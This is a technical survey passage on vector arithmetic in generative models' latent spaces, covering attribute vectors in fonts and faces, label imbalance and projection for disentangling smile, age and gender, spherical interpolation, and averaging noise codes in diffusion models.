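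Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, tested this kind of map on image generators. Their network computes a direction from the current code, takes a small step and repeats, so the path can bend and can differ between images. For comparison, they trained a single constant direction with the same objective of changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone. Human raters judged which edit better achieved the intended change, and the learned map led by 10 percentage points on faces and by 48 on outdoor scenes. A constant direction was therefore nearly good enough for many face edits, but much less suitable for changing a landscape. When the intended change was lush vegetation, for example, linear methods tended to make the ground greener, while the learned map added trees and grass.

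For type, *NIV* (Benedek, Shamir and Fried, 2026) comes close to what Carter and Nielsen proposed, although its network works on outlines instead of codes. The network learns from variable fonts, which are font files with built-in controls for properties such as weight and width. The designer of such a file specifies how far each point of each letter's outline moves when a control is set to its limit. The network predicts these movements for an ordinary font that has no controls. Averaged over several kinds of change, its typical error on fonts it had not seen was 0.052, against 0.144 for predicting no movement, a reduction of nearly two thirds. These errors are in units where the square in which designers draw a letter is 2 wide. This comparison does not show how much of the error a single fixed displacement would have removed.

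The finished font file still uses addition, so setting the weight control halfway moves every point half of its full distance. But each letter of each font has its own displacement. The file also stores corrections for combinations of controls, because the change from regular to bold and wide differs from the sum of the bold change and the wide change. Adding a bolding vector and a widening vector to a code would miss these interactions unless the decoder supplied them.

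### Whether attribute vectors lasted

In 2017 Carter and Nielsen thought it "unlikely that attribute vectors will last" and expected much better approaches within a few years. Better approaches to font design have since appeared, such as *NIV*, and generators have moved beyond small pixel images. In *FlowVecFont*, for example, Fujioka and Tanaka (2026) trained theirs on the outlines of five million characters. But straight lines between codes are still in use. *DesigNet* (2026) demonstrates its font model by moving in a straight line from one font's code to another's, which gradually changes the weight and slant.

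The forecast was wrong outside font design. Makarov describes adding a mean difference as the most common form of steering in language models. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) agrees, and uses this method to alter the Z boson signal in the output of a network that generates simulated pairs of muons, a kind of subatomic particle.

The mean difference needs no pairs of fonts and no training, which probably explains much of this. A linear map between codes of 40 numbers has 1,640 adjustable numbers (a 40-by-40 table and 40 offsets), but ten pairs of fonts supply only 400 target values to fit them. *CoralStyleCLIP* (2023) reports a similar trade-off in image editing, where a single direction takes much less time to train but a learned map is more precise.

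The objection to a single displacement has also persisted. Braun suggests that adding the same vector may be too limited an operation to suit every prompt. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model may represent one concept in several separate clusters. Their method gives each cluster its own displacement and moves a code by a mixture of these, weighted toward the nearest clusters.

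Makarov tested the method on toxic text in two small language models. At its standard settings it did no better than the plain mean difference, because it mixed the displacements nearly in proportion to cluster size, and mixing them in exactly those proportions gives the mean difference. A version with 32 clusters that relied mainly on the nearest ones did better. At three times the normal step, the mean difference removed 76–85% of the toxicity, and this version left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean difference did in one model and 51–61% less in the other. However, a nearly constant displacement built from the same clusters also left 14–30% less toxicity than the mean difference, so some of the gain may have come from finding a better single vector for this task.

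## Smile vectors and other face edits

Unbalanced examples may have caused serifs to fade in the font tool, though its makers did not test this. Such a test is possible with the face photographs in the CelebA collection, which have labels for smiling, being male, wearing glasses and other attributes. Anyone can use these labels to calculate which other attributes are mixed into a smile direction.

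### Averaging faces before subtracting

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala applied the word-vector arithmetic of king, man and woman to pictures. They trained an adversarial network on about 350,000 faces cropped from web images. Its generator turns a code of 100 random numbers into a picture. The model has no encoder to find the code for an existing photograph, so they generated faces, picked out some that showed a concept, and kept the codes that had produced them.

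Radford and colleagues took the code of a smiling woman, subtracted that of a neutral woman, and added that of a neutral man, which should decode to a smiling man. The results were unstable when they used one face per concept. When they first averaged the codes of three faces per concept, the outputs became stable and showed the expected smiling man.

One reason is that a single code also determines the hair, the lighting and the angle of the head, and all of these affect the result of the subtraction. Averaging three codes cuts the variance from these incidental features to a third. Length probably matters too. In 100 dimensions, unrelated codes are nearly at right angles, so adding and subtracting three of them gives a vector about √3, or 1.7, times as long as a typical code. The average of three unrelated codes is shorter than a typical code by the same factor. Adding and subtracting three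 such averages therefore gives a vector of roughly typical length, like the codes the generator was trained on.

The team also made a "turn" vector from averaged codes of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding it in small steps to randomly chosen faces reliably turned their heads, which showed that the direction transferred to other faces. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced only a noisy overlap of faces, because the features of different faces do not line up.

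Larsen and colleagues combined a variational autoencoder with an adversarial network, so their model could encode real photographs. They trained it on CelebA's 202,599 images without the labels, then used the labels, instead of examples picked by eye, to compute one mean difference for each of the 40 attributes. When they added the vector for bangs, the new hair matched the colour and texture of the hair already in the picture. The vector was the same for every face, so the decoder must have made that adjustment, as it did with the bar of the bold "A".

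They also expected trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In their own pictures, for example, being a man is strongly tied to having a moustache. Most men in photographs have no moustache, but nearly everyone who has one is a man, and this imbalance affects the result of the subtraction.

### Editing in the features of a classifier

In 2017, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues showed in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* that the method does not need a generator. They represented each image by its activations at three layers of VGG-19, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. The direction for facial hair, for example, was the difference between the mean activations for images of men with and without it.

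A classifier has no decoder, so to see the result of an edit, the team had to search for an image whose activations were as close as possible to the edited ones. The search starts from some image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to reduce the mismatch, with a small penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It took 20 seconds for a picture of 200 by 200 pixels and five minutes for one of 1,280 by 960. For the smaller picture, the three layers hold about a million numbers, compared with 120,000 for the pixels' colours. Most codes in such a space match no image exactly, so the search returns the closest image it can find.

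Upchurch and colleagues also chose new examples for every photograph. From each group, they kept the 100 faces most similar to the one in the photograph, measuring similarity by counting matching labels or comparing activations. This reduces bias because if the older and younger faces are all of men like the one in the photograph, the difference between the groups contains little besides age. It also gives each photograph its own displacement, instead of using the same one for every input as the font tool does.

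They compared the method with the model of Larsen and colleagues on 38 photographs of men and six attributes. Crowd workers, asked to choose the picture that better showed the attribute while keeping the person's identity, preferred the classifier method by 12 to 1. The ratio was lowest for ageing (4.6 to 1) and highest for eyeglasses (38 to 1). This is strong evidence that the classifier method produces better pictures, but weaker evidence that it finds better directions, because an autoencoder has to rebuild the whole face from a short code and loses some of the likeness before any edit, whereas the classifier method's search keeps most of the original photograph.

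The team also varied the number of examples in a related task, filling in a missing part of a face by adding the difference between complete pictures and pictures with that part blanked out. With too few examples, the filled-in skin did not match the rest of the face in age or tone, and with too many, one face got a nose with two tips because the average mixed faces turned left with faces turned right. Shoes, which were less well aligned than the faces, showed ghosting along their outlines. The method also cannot rotate an object, because it depends on the same part being in the same place in every picture.

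### The smile vector that changed gender

White ran an online service that added smiles to photographs or removed them, using mean differences over CelebA's labels. Removing a smile also made faces look more male. The cause is visible in a count of the labels:

| | Smiling | Not smiling | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Women | 31% | 27% | 58% |
| Everyone | 48% | 52% | 100% |

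Men make up 17/48, or 35%, of the smilers and 25/52, or 48%, of the non-smilers. (White writes that 42% of the men and 58% of the women smile, but those figures are the shares of men and women in the whole collection. From the table, the rates are 40% and 53%.)

The size of the bias follows if the effects add. Suppose that smiling shifts a code by a vector s on average, and being male by a vector m, whatever the other label. The centroid of the smilers then contains s + 0.35m, and the centroid of the non-smilers contains 0.48m. Subtracting, with the fractions unrounded,

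d = s + (17/48 − 25/52)m ≈ s − 0.13m

Adding a smile thus subtracts about an eighth of the average difference between men and women, and removing a smile adds the same amount. Doubling the step raises this to a quarter. The bias is a fixed share of the vector, so collecting more photographs in the same proportions would not reduce it.

White fixed this by repeating some examples until the data were balanced across both labels. The network doesn't need retraining, because repeating codes only changes their weights in an average. With men as half of each group, the sum becomes s + 0.5m − 0.5m = s. Even if the effects do not add, the result is the average of the smile difference among men and the smile difference among women. In White's pictures, removing smiles this way no longer added male features, though White did not measure the change with a classifier.

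The same treatment works when the link between two attributes is real and not an accident of who was photographed. People who smile for a camera usually open their mouths:

| | Mouth open | Mouth closed |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 36% | 12% |
| Not smiling | 12% | 40% |

By the same calculation, the raw smile vector contains 36/48 − 12/52, or 0.52, of the effect of an open mouth, and the raw open-mouth vector contains 0.52 of the effect of a smile. This is four times the coefficient for gender, so adding the raw smile vector mostly produces open-mouthed smiles. After balancing, White could produce a closed-mouth smile or an open mouth without a smile. These two rarer combinations each make up 12% of the data, which leaves thousands of photographs to average. If almost nobody smiled with a closed mouth, the balanced vector would depend on a handful of faces.

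Balancing also requires a label for the attribute being balanced. CelebA has no label for brightness, so when White's blur vector also brightened faces, White could not correct it by reweighting the examples. White instead built a new vector from artificially blurred copies. This method works only for changes that a program can make to a photograph, such as blurring, and in 2016 no simple filter could make a face smile.

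### What the dot-product score misses

As classifiers, White's mean differences averaged 86%, nearly matching a network trained for the task, but lopsided labels account for much of that near-tie. White's tables give the split for three labels that are close to even, and on these the gap is much wider:

| Label | Share with the label | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Network trained for the task |
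|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48% | 87% | 68% | 92% |
| Male | 42% | 81% | 80% | 98% |
| Mouth open | 48% | 78% | 67% | 92% |

The autoencoder averages 82% on these three, against 94% for the trained network. Guessing would score between 52% and 58%, so the mean differences clearly carry information, but they are much less accurate than the overall average suggests.

The score would not have exposed the gender bias either. Women in CelebA smile more often than men, so a smile vector that also points away from male features may even classify smiles slightly better as a result. White noticed the bias by looking at edited faces.

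### A learned space between the code and the picture

In the models so far, the generator works directly from codes drawn from a distribution fixed in advance, usually a bell-shaped one that is the same in every direction. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that fixing the distribution forces attributes to become entangled.

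In such a cloud, positions along perpendicular directions are statistically independent. Suppose half of the generated faces are male, half have long hair, and the two attributes lie along perpendicular directions. Then a quarter of all random codes must decode to long-haired men, even if the training photographs contain none. To match such photographs, a generator has to tilt or bend its directions until that combination disappears.

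Their generator, StyleGAN, adds a small eight-layer network that turns the random code, in a space called Z, into a second code of 512 numbers, in a space called W. The second code controls every layer of the generator. The distribution of codes in W isn't fixed in advance, so the added network can leave a gap where the long-haired men would be and keep the directions for hair and gender straight. Karras and colleagues expect training to favour this, because a realistic face should be easier to draw from a code that separates its attributes.

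They measured the effect in two ways:

- *Path length* is a measure of how abruptly the picture changes along a path between two random codes. They decoded two points very close together on the path, scored the visible difference with an image-recognition network, divided by the square of the step, and averaged over 100,000 samples.
- *Separability* is a measure of how well flat boundaries divide the codes by attribute. They generated 200,000 faces, had classifiers label them for CelebA's 40 attributes, and dropped the half with the least certain labels. For each attribute they fitted the best flat boundary and calculated how much uncertainty about the label remained once the side of the boundary was known. The score is the exponential of the total, so perfect separation scores 1.

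Lower is better for both. All these networks learned from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 varied faces that the team gathered from Flickr.

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with the extra eight-layer network | Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| The same network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN without the extra network | Z | 283.5 | 9.88 |
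| StyleGAN | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they describe two spaces inside the same network. W is far better than Z there, but partly because Z became much worse when the team added the extra network. Once the attributes could be kept in order in W, they no longer had to be in Z. W also does better than the traditional generator in the first row, but by a smaller margin.

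The separability scores also look further apart than they are, because the exponential compounds small differences over 40 attributes. A score of 10.78 corresponds to an average remaining uncertainty of 0.06 per attribute, and 3.79 to 0.03, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Flat boundaries already worked fairly well in the traditional Z once the uncertain faces were removed.

One further measurement bears on edits. When Karras and colleagues took samples only at the ends of each path, W's path length in the third row fell from 324.5 to 212.2, while Z's hardly moved. They had expected this, because a straight line in W can cross regions to which no random code leads, and the generator has had no training there. (In Z they used spherical interpolation, which the next section explains.)

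### Subtracting one direction from another

Two attributes that tend to occur together can also be separated after their directions have been found. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) describe a method called InterFaceGAN in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses with a classifier trained on CelebA. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used 70% of them to fit a flat boundary between the two groups' latent codes. The attribute's direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary.

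This is a reading vector, not a mean difference. In Z the two should point in nearly the same direction, because the codes are spread equally in all directions around the center, so the average codes on the two sides of a flat boundary differ only perpendicular to it. The codes in W need not be spread this way, so the two vectors may point in different directions there.

The first tests used Progressive GAN, an earlier generator that has only the space Z. The boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme faces. On all the other faces, including the ambiguous ones, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose.

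In Z the angle between two directions has a direct statistical meaning. If z is a random code, the correlation between the scores n₁·z and n₂·z equals n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between the directions. So a generator that reproduces the correlations of its training photographs cannot also have perpendicular directions, at least as long as the scores are linear. The measurements agree with this fairly well:

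| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

Shen and colleagues describe smile as almost orthogonal to the other attributes. The correlation between smiling and male in White's table is not much stronger, at −0.13, but its effect was clearly visible.

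With a cosine of 0.49, ageing a woman's face made it look male. The repair is to subtract from the age direction the part that lies along the gender direction:

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

For example, if the gender direction is (1,0) and the age direction is (0.49,0.87), one step along the age direction raises the gender score by 0.49. Subtracting the gender component gives (0,0.87). A step in this new direction leaves the gender score unchanged and raises the age score by 0.76 instead of 1, so the same amount of ageing takes about a third more steps. To hold several attributes fixed, one subtracts the component that lies in the span of their directions. Shen and colleagues used this to add glasses without changing age or gender.

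Projection and balancing can produce different smile vectors. If smiling makes a face look slightly less masculine, a balanced smile vector keeps that change, since it occurs among both men and women. Projection removes it along with the rest of the vector's gender component. Projection guarantees a constant gender score, but the face's apparent gender stays constant only to the extent that the score tracks it in the generated images.

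### Perpendicular directions that still interfere

A longer 2020 study, also titled *InterFaceGAN*, measured these side effects by running edited faces through the attribute classifier again. In Progressive GAN, moving faces along the age direction without projection raised the age score by 0.50 and the gender score by 0.35. In StyleGAN's W space, a similar edit raised the age score by 0.54 and the gender score by only 0.03, but it still raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20.

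Projection cannot stop age edits from adding glasses in StyleGAN's W space, because the directions for age and eyeglasses are already almost perpendicular, which leaves almost nothing to subtract. According to Shen and colleagues, StyleGAN sometimes stores attributes that occur together as one combined style, and its age direction includes glasses. Moving along that direction barely changes the linear eyeglasses score, but the generator does not draw glasses according to that score. The 2020 study suggests that the linear boundaries between faces with and without an attribute may be inaccurate in W, and that curved ones might work better.

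Edits in StyleGAN's W space preserved identity better than edits in its Z space. The study used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after each edit, scoring the change in identity from 0 (the same features) to 1. Ageing a face scored 0.47 in Z and 0.28 in W, while changing its gender scored 0.51 in Z and 0.40 in W. Smile edits changed identity least in both spaces, scoring 0.31 in Z and 0.21 in W.

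The correction also has to be worked out separately for each set of photographs. Smile and gender are entangled in FFHQ, but the same study found that they are not entangled in CelebA-HQ, the high-resolution version of CelebA on which Progressive GAN was trained.

Edits also fail when the step is too long. Shen and colleagues found that edits close to the boundary worked well, but beyond a distance of about 5 from it, the face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, so the generator had almost never received such codes in training. The researchers attribute the failure to the assumption of a straight line and suggest more flexible paths.

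Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021) tested curved paths on four generators in *WarpedGANSpace*. Their method learns a set of smooth functions over the representation space and, at each step, moves in the direction that increases one of them fastest, so the direction changes along the path and depends on the starting face. Straight paths are a special case. The curved paths changed attributes more before image quality declined, and they had fewer side effects. But the straight paths in the comparison came from methods that find directions without labels, so the result does not show how much a curved path would improve on a balanced or projected smile vector.

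### An ageing direction in 2026

These problems also appear together in *PolyGandr*, a more recent interface for exploring image generators. For faces, Li and colleagues used StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues added a penalty on path length to StyleGAN2's training so that the picture changes more evenly as the code changes. PolyGandr lays out 20,000 generated faces on a flat map but does its arithmetic on the 512 numbers that the extra network outputs, as in W.

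To make an ageing direction, the user places one marker over a region of older faces and another over a region of younger ones. The program takes a weighted average of the codes near each marker and subtracts one average from the other. Li and colleagues applied one such direction to a man's face and a woman's face. Both aged as intended, but the woman's face also looked more male at the far end of its path.

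An ageing direction that also adds masculinity is enough to explain why the drift appeared only there. Suppose a full step adds 1 unit of masculinity and the woman starts 0.8 units on the female side of the boundary. Her face still looks female after half a step, but looks male after a full step. The man starts on the male side and moves farther from the boundary, so testing the direction only on men would not reveal the fault.

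Li and colleagues then changed which younger faces contributed to the negative example and kept the rest of the edit the same. With the new direction, the woman aged and remained a woman to the end of the path. The most likely explanation is that the first set of younger faces had a higher proportion of women than the older set, so subtracting it added some "male" along with "old", although they do not report the composition of either set. If so, they were doing White's balancing by hand. This approach needs no labels, but the user has to notice the fault, and Li and colleagues show it for only one face, judged by eye.

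## Straight walks between the codes of image generators

A linear walk moves a code in a straight line toward a second code. Unlike smile and age edits, which follow a concept direction, it needs no labels. The generator decodes evenly spaced points along the line into pictures. As White notes, researchers use such walks to show that a generator has not simply memorised its training pictures, and designers use them for smooth transitions between images. But the pictures in the middle of the line are often much worse than those at the ends, commonly because the codes there are too close to the origin.

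### Why the midpoint is too short

Many image generators learn from random codes whose numbers come independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of each number averages 1, so a code of d numbers has a squared length of about d and a length of about √d. The lengths vary little. With d = 100, the typical length is 10 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so nearly all codes are between 8 and 12 long.

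Few codes lie near the origin, even though the bell curve is highest there, because that region has so little volume. In 100 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2^100, which far outweighs the higher density near the centre. Almost all codes therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin, and a straight line between two of them passes through the inside of the shell.

Each number in the midpoint is the average of two independent numbers. This halves the variance, so the squared length falls to about d/2 and the length to √(d/2). For the average of N codes, the variance falls to 1/N and the length to √(d/N). With d = 100, a single code has length 10, the midpoint of two has length 7.1, and the average of 32 has length 1.8.

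Only about seven in a million random codes have a length of 7.1 or less, so the generator was trained on almost no codes as short as the midpoint, and on none of length 1.8.

Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, tested how much this matters by training adversarial networks on CelebA's faces with codes of different sizes. Straight walks gave good faces throughout when the codes had few numbers, but the faces quickly got worse as the codes grew. They also used the discriminator, the network trained to spot fakes, to score how realistic the pictures were along 1,000 straight walks. The score fell sharply around the midpoint. These walks joined codes on opposite sides of the origin and passed through it, which makes them a harsher test than walks between two random codes.

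### Walking along an arc

In 2016 White proposed replacing the line with an arc that stays in the shell. The formula, called spherical linear interpolation or slerp, comes from a 1985 method for animating rotations. If θ is the angle between the codes z₀ and z₁, and t runs from 0 to 1, the points on the walk are

h(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] z₀ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] z₁

For example, the codes (6,8) and (8,−6) both have length 10 and lie at right angles. Their ordinary midpoint, (7,1), has length 7.1. In the formula, t = ½ gives both codes the weight sin 45° / sin 90°, or 0.71. The weighted sum is (9.9,1.4), which has length 10. When two codes are equally long, every point on the arc between them has that length.

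White compared straight and spherical walks between the same endpoints in an adversarial network of the type that Radford and colleagues had introduced. Only the straight walks produced weak pictures in the middle. White judged this by eye from a few examples.

Kilcher and colleagues object that the arc can be long and unstable. Between opposite points of a sphere, it is 57% longer than the straight line. Infinitely many arcs between these points are equally short, so a tiny change to one endpoint can send the walk around a different side of the sphere. When they walked between faces with opposite codes, the arc passed through realistic faces that often barely resembled either endpoint. The discriminator rated these faces as highly as the endpoints, so its ratings could not reveal the problem.

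But two random codes of 100 numbers are rarely close to opposite. The angle between them is almost always between 73 and 107 degrees, and at a right angle the arc is only 11% longer than the line. The objection therefore matters more for short codes and deliberately chosen pairs than for the random pairs that most demonstrations use.

They also point out that slerp gives up the simple arithmetic of adding and subtracting codes. To keep that arithmetic, they changed the distribution of the training codes. Their method draws each code's direction at random and its squared length separately, from a gamma distribution that favours small values. At one setting, lengths are distributed like the absolute value of one normally distributed number, however many numbers the code has. A midpoint is still shorter than its endpoints, at roughly 0.7 of the typical length, but about half of all training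 codes are now at least that short.

The benefit is easy to quantify. A standard measure of how far two distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 15 between the squared lengths of random codes and of midpoints when d = 100, and it grows in proportion to d. With the new distribution it stays at 0.15 for any d. (Kilcher and colleagues print 0.35, but their formula gives 0.15.)

Straight walks through the retrained networks produced smooth transitions between faces. The midpoints tended to be ordinary faces looking straight ahead. These walks also joined opposite codes, so every midpoint lay close to the origin. The middle face was therefore plausible but depended very little on the faces at the two ends.

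Concept directions became slightly more consistent too. Kilcher and colleagues compared the direction for one attribute when a second attribute was present with the direction when it was absent. The average squared difference between the two, as a share of the codes' mean squared length, fell from 0.0075 to 0.0056. However, the remedy requires training a new generator, so it cannot repair walks in an existing one.

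### Noise codes in diffusion models

Most of the later work on this problem concerns diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove varying amounts of random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. If the steps add no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture, so it serves as the picture's code.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of such models, compresses pictures with an autoencoder and runs the whole process on the compressed versions. Each picture therefore has both a noise code at the start of the process and a clean code at the end, which the decoder turns into pixels.

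Each noise code in Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 36,864 numbers and a typical length of 192. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, so a midpoint with length 136 is about 80 standard deviations too short.

In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on this model. They took photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and found a noise code for each by running the denoising steps in reverse (inversion). They walked between the codes of 1,250 pairs of photographs, each pair from one class, and averaged the codes of groups of 3 to 25. They used an image classifier to check whether the results still belonged to the class. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how far the features of the generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

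| Method | Walks: class kept | Walks: FID | Averages: class kept | Averages: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or plain average | 3.9% | 199 | 0.3% | 310 |
| Spherical interpolation | 64.6% | 42.6 | | |
| Average rescaled to length √d | | | 44.6% | 88.4 |
| Bodin and colleagues' formula | 67.4% | 38.9 | 46.3% | 87.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from restoring the length, and these measurements support White's diagnosis. The differences between the methods that restore length are much smaller, and for averages they could be due to chance.

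The formula in the last row follows from the variances. If someone multiplies independent standard normal codes by weights w₁, w₂ and so on and adds them up, each number in the sum has a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. Dividing by the square root of that sum brings the variance back to 1:

z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …) / √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

For a midpoint, the weights are ½ and ½, their squares add up to ½, and dividing by the square root of that sum lengthens the code by a factor of about 1.4. Unlike slerp, the formula works for any number of codes and for negative weights, so it covers vector arithmetic. Adding one code to a starting code and subtracting another uses the weights 1, 1 and −1, so the formula divides the result by √3. This removes the excess length that probably spoiled Radford and colleagues' edits with single faces.

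The guarantee depends on the codes being independent. For example, averaging a code with itself should leave it unchanged, but the formula would make it 1.4 times as long. The codes must also come from the right distribution, which is a problem for codes obtained from photographs.

### When the right length is not enough

Bodin and colleagues show that a code can have the right length and still fail. They gave two Stable Diffusion models a code whose numbers were all equal, scaled to the most likely length for a random code. Neither model produced a proper picture, but both produced realistic pictures from ordinary random codes rescaled to that same length. The models evidently rely on other properties of random noise, such as its numbers being spread out.

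Inversion can produce codes that lack these properties. Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 photographs and tested whether the numbers in each code looked like draws from a bell curve. Some codes reproduced their photograph accurately but failed the test badly, and spherical walks between such codes often gave poor pictures. Rejecting the codes that failed avoided many of these poor results. *There and Back Again* (2024) compares inverted codes with the noise that originally generated the pictures. It reports that walks between the original random noises keep a constant quality along the whole path, which is further reason to suspect inversion.

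Averaging codes makes even a tiny fault in them serious. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, averaged the inverted codes of 2, 8, 32, 48, 64 and 96 ImageNet photographs of tree frogs. Plain averages soon gave washed-out pictures with little detail. Rescaling each average to the normal length of a code fixed this for small groups, but the pictures from large groups were still degraded.

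The proposed explanation is that all the inverted codes share a small bias. Each code is then z = b + e, where b is the shared bias and e is proper random noise. Averaging N codes leaves b unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of √N. Rescaling then multiplies both by about √N, which returns the noise to its original size but leaves a bias of √N times b. For example, a bias that raises some of a code's numbers by 0.05 raises them by 0.07 after averaging and rescaling two codes, and by 0.4 with 64 codes.

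Landolsi and Kahl measured the bias in averaged codes from eight ImageNet classes, and apart from a few outliers it did grow roughly in proportion to √N. To rule out a mismatch between the photographs and what the model had learned, they generated pictures with the model, added a little noise and inverted the results. The averages still failed. One possible source of the bias is that the noise schedule in Stable Diffusion 1.5 never reaches pure noise, so about 7% of the clean code remains in the noise code. This cannot be the whole cause, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 corrects the schedule and still has the problem.

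Bodin and colleagues' formula also multiplies an equally weighted average of N codes by √N, so it should amplify a shared bias just as much. They recommend running a statistical test on inverted codes before combining them, but averaging and rescaling 64 codes can make a bias matter even if it is far too small to matter in one.

Landolsi and Kahl's remedy is to average the channel means separately from the rest of the code. A noise code consists of several channels (4 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 in version 3.5), each covering the whole picture. They subtract each channel's mean from every code, average the remainders across the codes and rescale the result to the normal length. They then add back each channel's mean, averaged across the codes but not amplified.

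To test this, they generated pictures from 1,000 averages for each of ten ImageNet classes, with up to 64 photographs in each average. They scored the pictures by FID and by their distance from the class's typical picture according to CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in the same space. They report the scores only as curves. With rescaling alone, both scores got much worse as more photographs were averaged, and they began to worsen well before the pictures had visible faults. Subtracting one overall mean per code helped slightly, and doing so channel by channel helped a lot. Even then, pictures from large averages lost some detail and had oversaturated colours.

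### Averaged chairs

Mixing the clean codes at the other end of the process causes a different problem. Li and colleagues generated 4,000 chairs in six styles with Stable Diffusion XL and used their PolyGandr interface to mix the chairs' clean codes. When they decoded a weighted average directly, the chair came out blurred. *Interpolating between Images with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that mixing clean codes without any further diffusion "completely fails to generate reasonable images".

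Li and colleagues attribute the blur to averaging, which both reduces the variation within a code, much as it shortens a noise code, and combines structures that do not fit together. If one chair has a leg where the other has empty space, the average contains half of each. Scaling up the code does not remove this mixture.

Two other findings suggest that length matters less for clean codes. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) reports that the decoder is less sensitive to a clean code's length than to its direction. When Landolsi and Kahl added the same offsets to a code before and after denoising, those added afterwards had hardly any visible effect until they were quite large.

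To restore sharpness, Li and colleagues added noise to the averaged code, up to a fixed step in the noising process, and denoised it again. The model then produced a coherent chair. They did not measure whether that chair still lay between the two chairs whose codes were averaged, and its sharpness alone does not show that it did, since the model can produce a sharp chair from pure noise.

The result of a straight walk between two images in a diffusion model depends on how much noise is added first. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) tested this on faces by mixing noisy versions of two photographs and denoising the result. With 500 of 1,000 noise steps, the walk smoothly changed pose, skin tone, hairstyle and expression, but not eyewear. With all 1,000 steps, it produced new faces. The published noise schedule explains the difference, since the picture's own values remain at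 28% of their original strength after 500 steps and at less than 1% after 1,000.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to ImageNet photographs, denoised them, and compared each result with the original using an image-recognition network. When they stopped adding noise before about halfway through the process, the new picture usually showed the same class of object. Around the halfway point, the class changed abruptly, but small details changed gradually and could survive. One dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car's headlights became the armrests of a sofa.

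A chair made beyond such a threshold could therefore have one parent's armrests and still be a new design. The threshold also differs between models. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) puts it about halfway through the process for DiT-XL and very close to the end for Stable Diffusion 3 medium. Neither figure necessarily holds for Stable Diffusion XL, and Li and colleagues say only that their noise level is fixed.

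A smooth sequence of chairs also would not show whether the averaged code determines the design. The random settings were the same for every point, so neighbouring chairs may look alike partly because they share the same added noise. Repeating the procedure with different noise would be more informative. The chair should stay much the same if the averaged code determines its design, but change each time if the generator is producing a new sample.

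*Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) places image codes on a sphere and uses an angle to set how much noise to add before decoding, which controls the trade-off between sharpness and faithfulness. At 0 degrees, the decoder reproduces a picture from outside the training set with a waffle-like texture, while at 85 degrees the picture is sharper but drifts toward the training images. Its predecessor, *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026), describes walks on which a cheetah suddenly becomes a cat or a dog, with no hybrid in between. The paper counts this as a strength because such hybrids never occur in the training data. That helps someone who wants realistic samples, but a designer looking for a chair halfway between two others would get a jump from one to the other.

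### Molecules that a program can check

People have to judge the validity of generated pictures themselves or rely on indirect scores such as FID. In *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules*, Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016) trained a variational autoencoder whose outputs a program can check. The training data were 250,000 drug-like molecules written in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule as a line of text. Benzene, for example, is c1ccccc1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. If either 1 is missing, the string doesn't describe a molecule. The chemistry program RDKit parses each decoded string and rejects those that break the rules.

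The share of decoded strings that were valid ranged from 70% to less than 1%, depending on factors such as the number of atoms and how densely the training molecules covered that part of the representation space. The decoder samples each character from its predicted probabilities, so one code can produce many different strings, and one invalid string doesn't prove that the code is useless.

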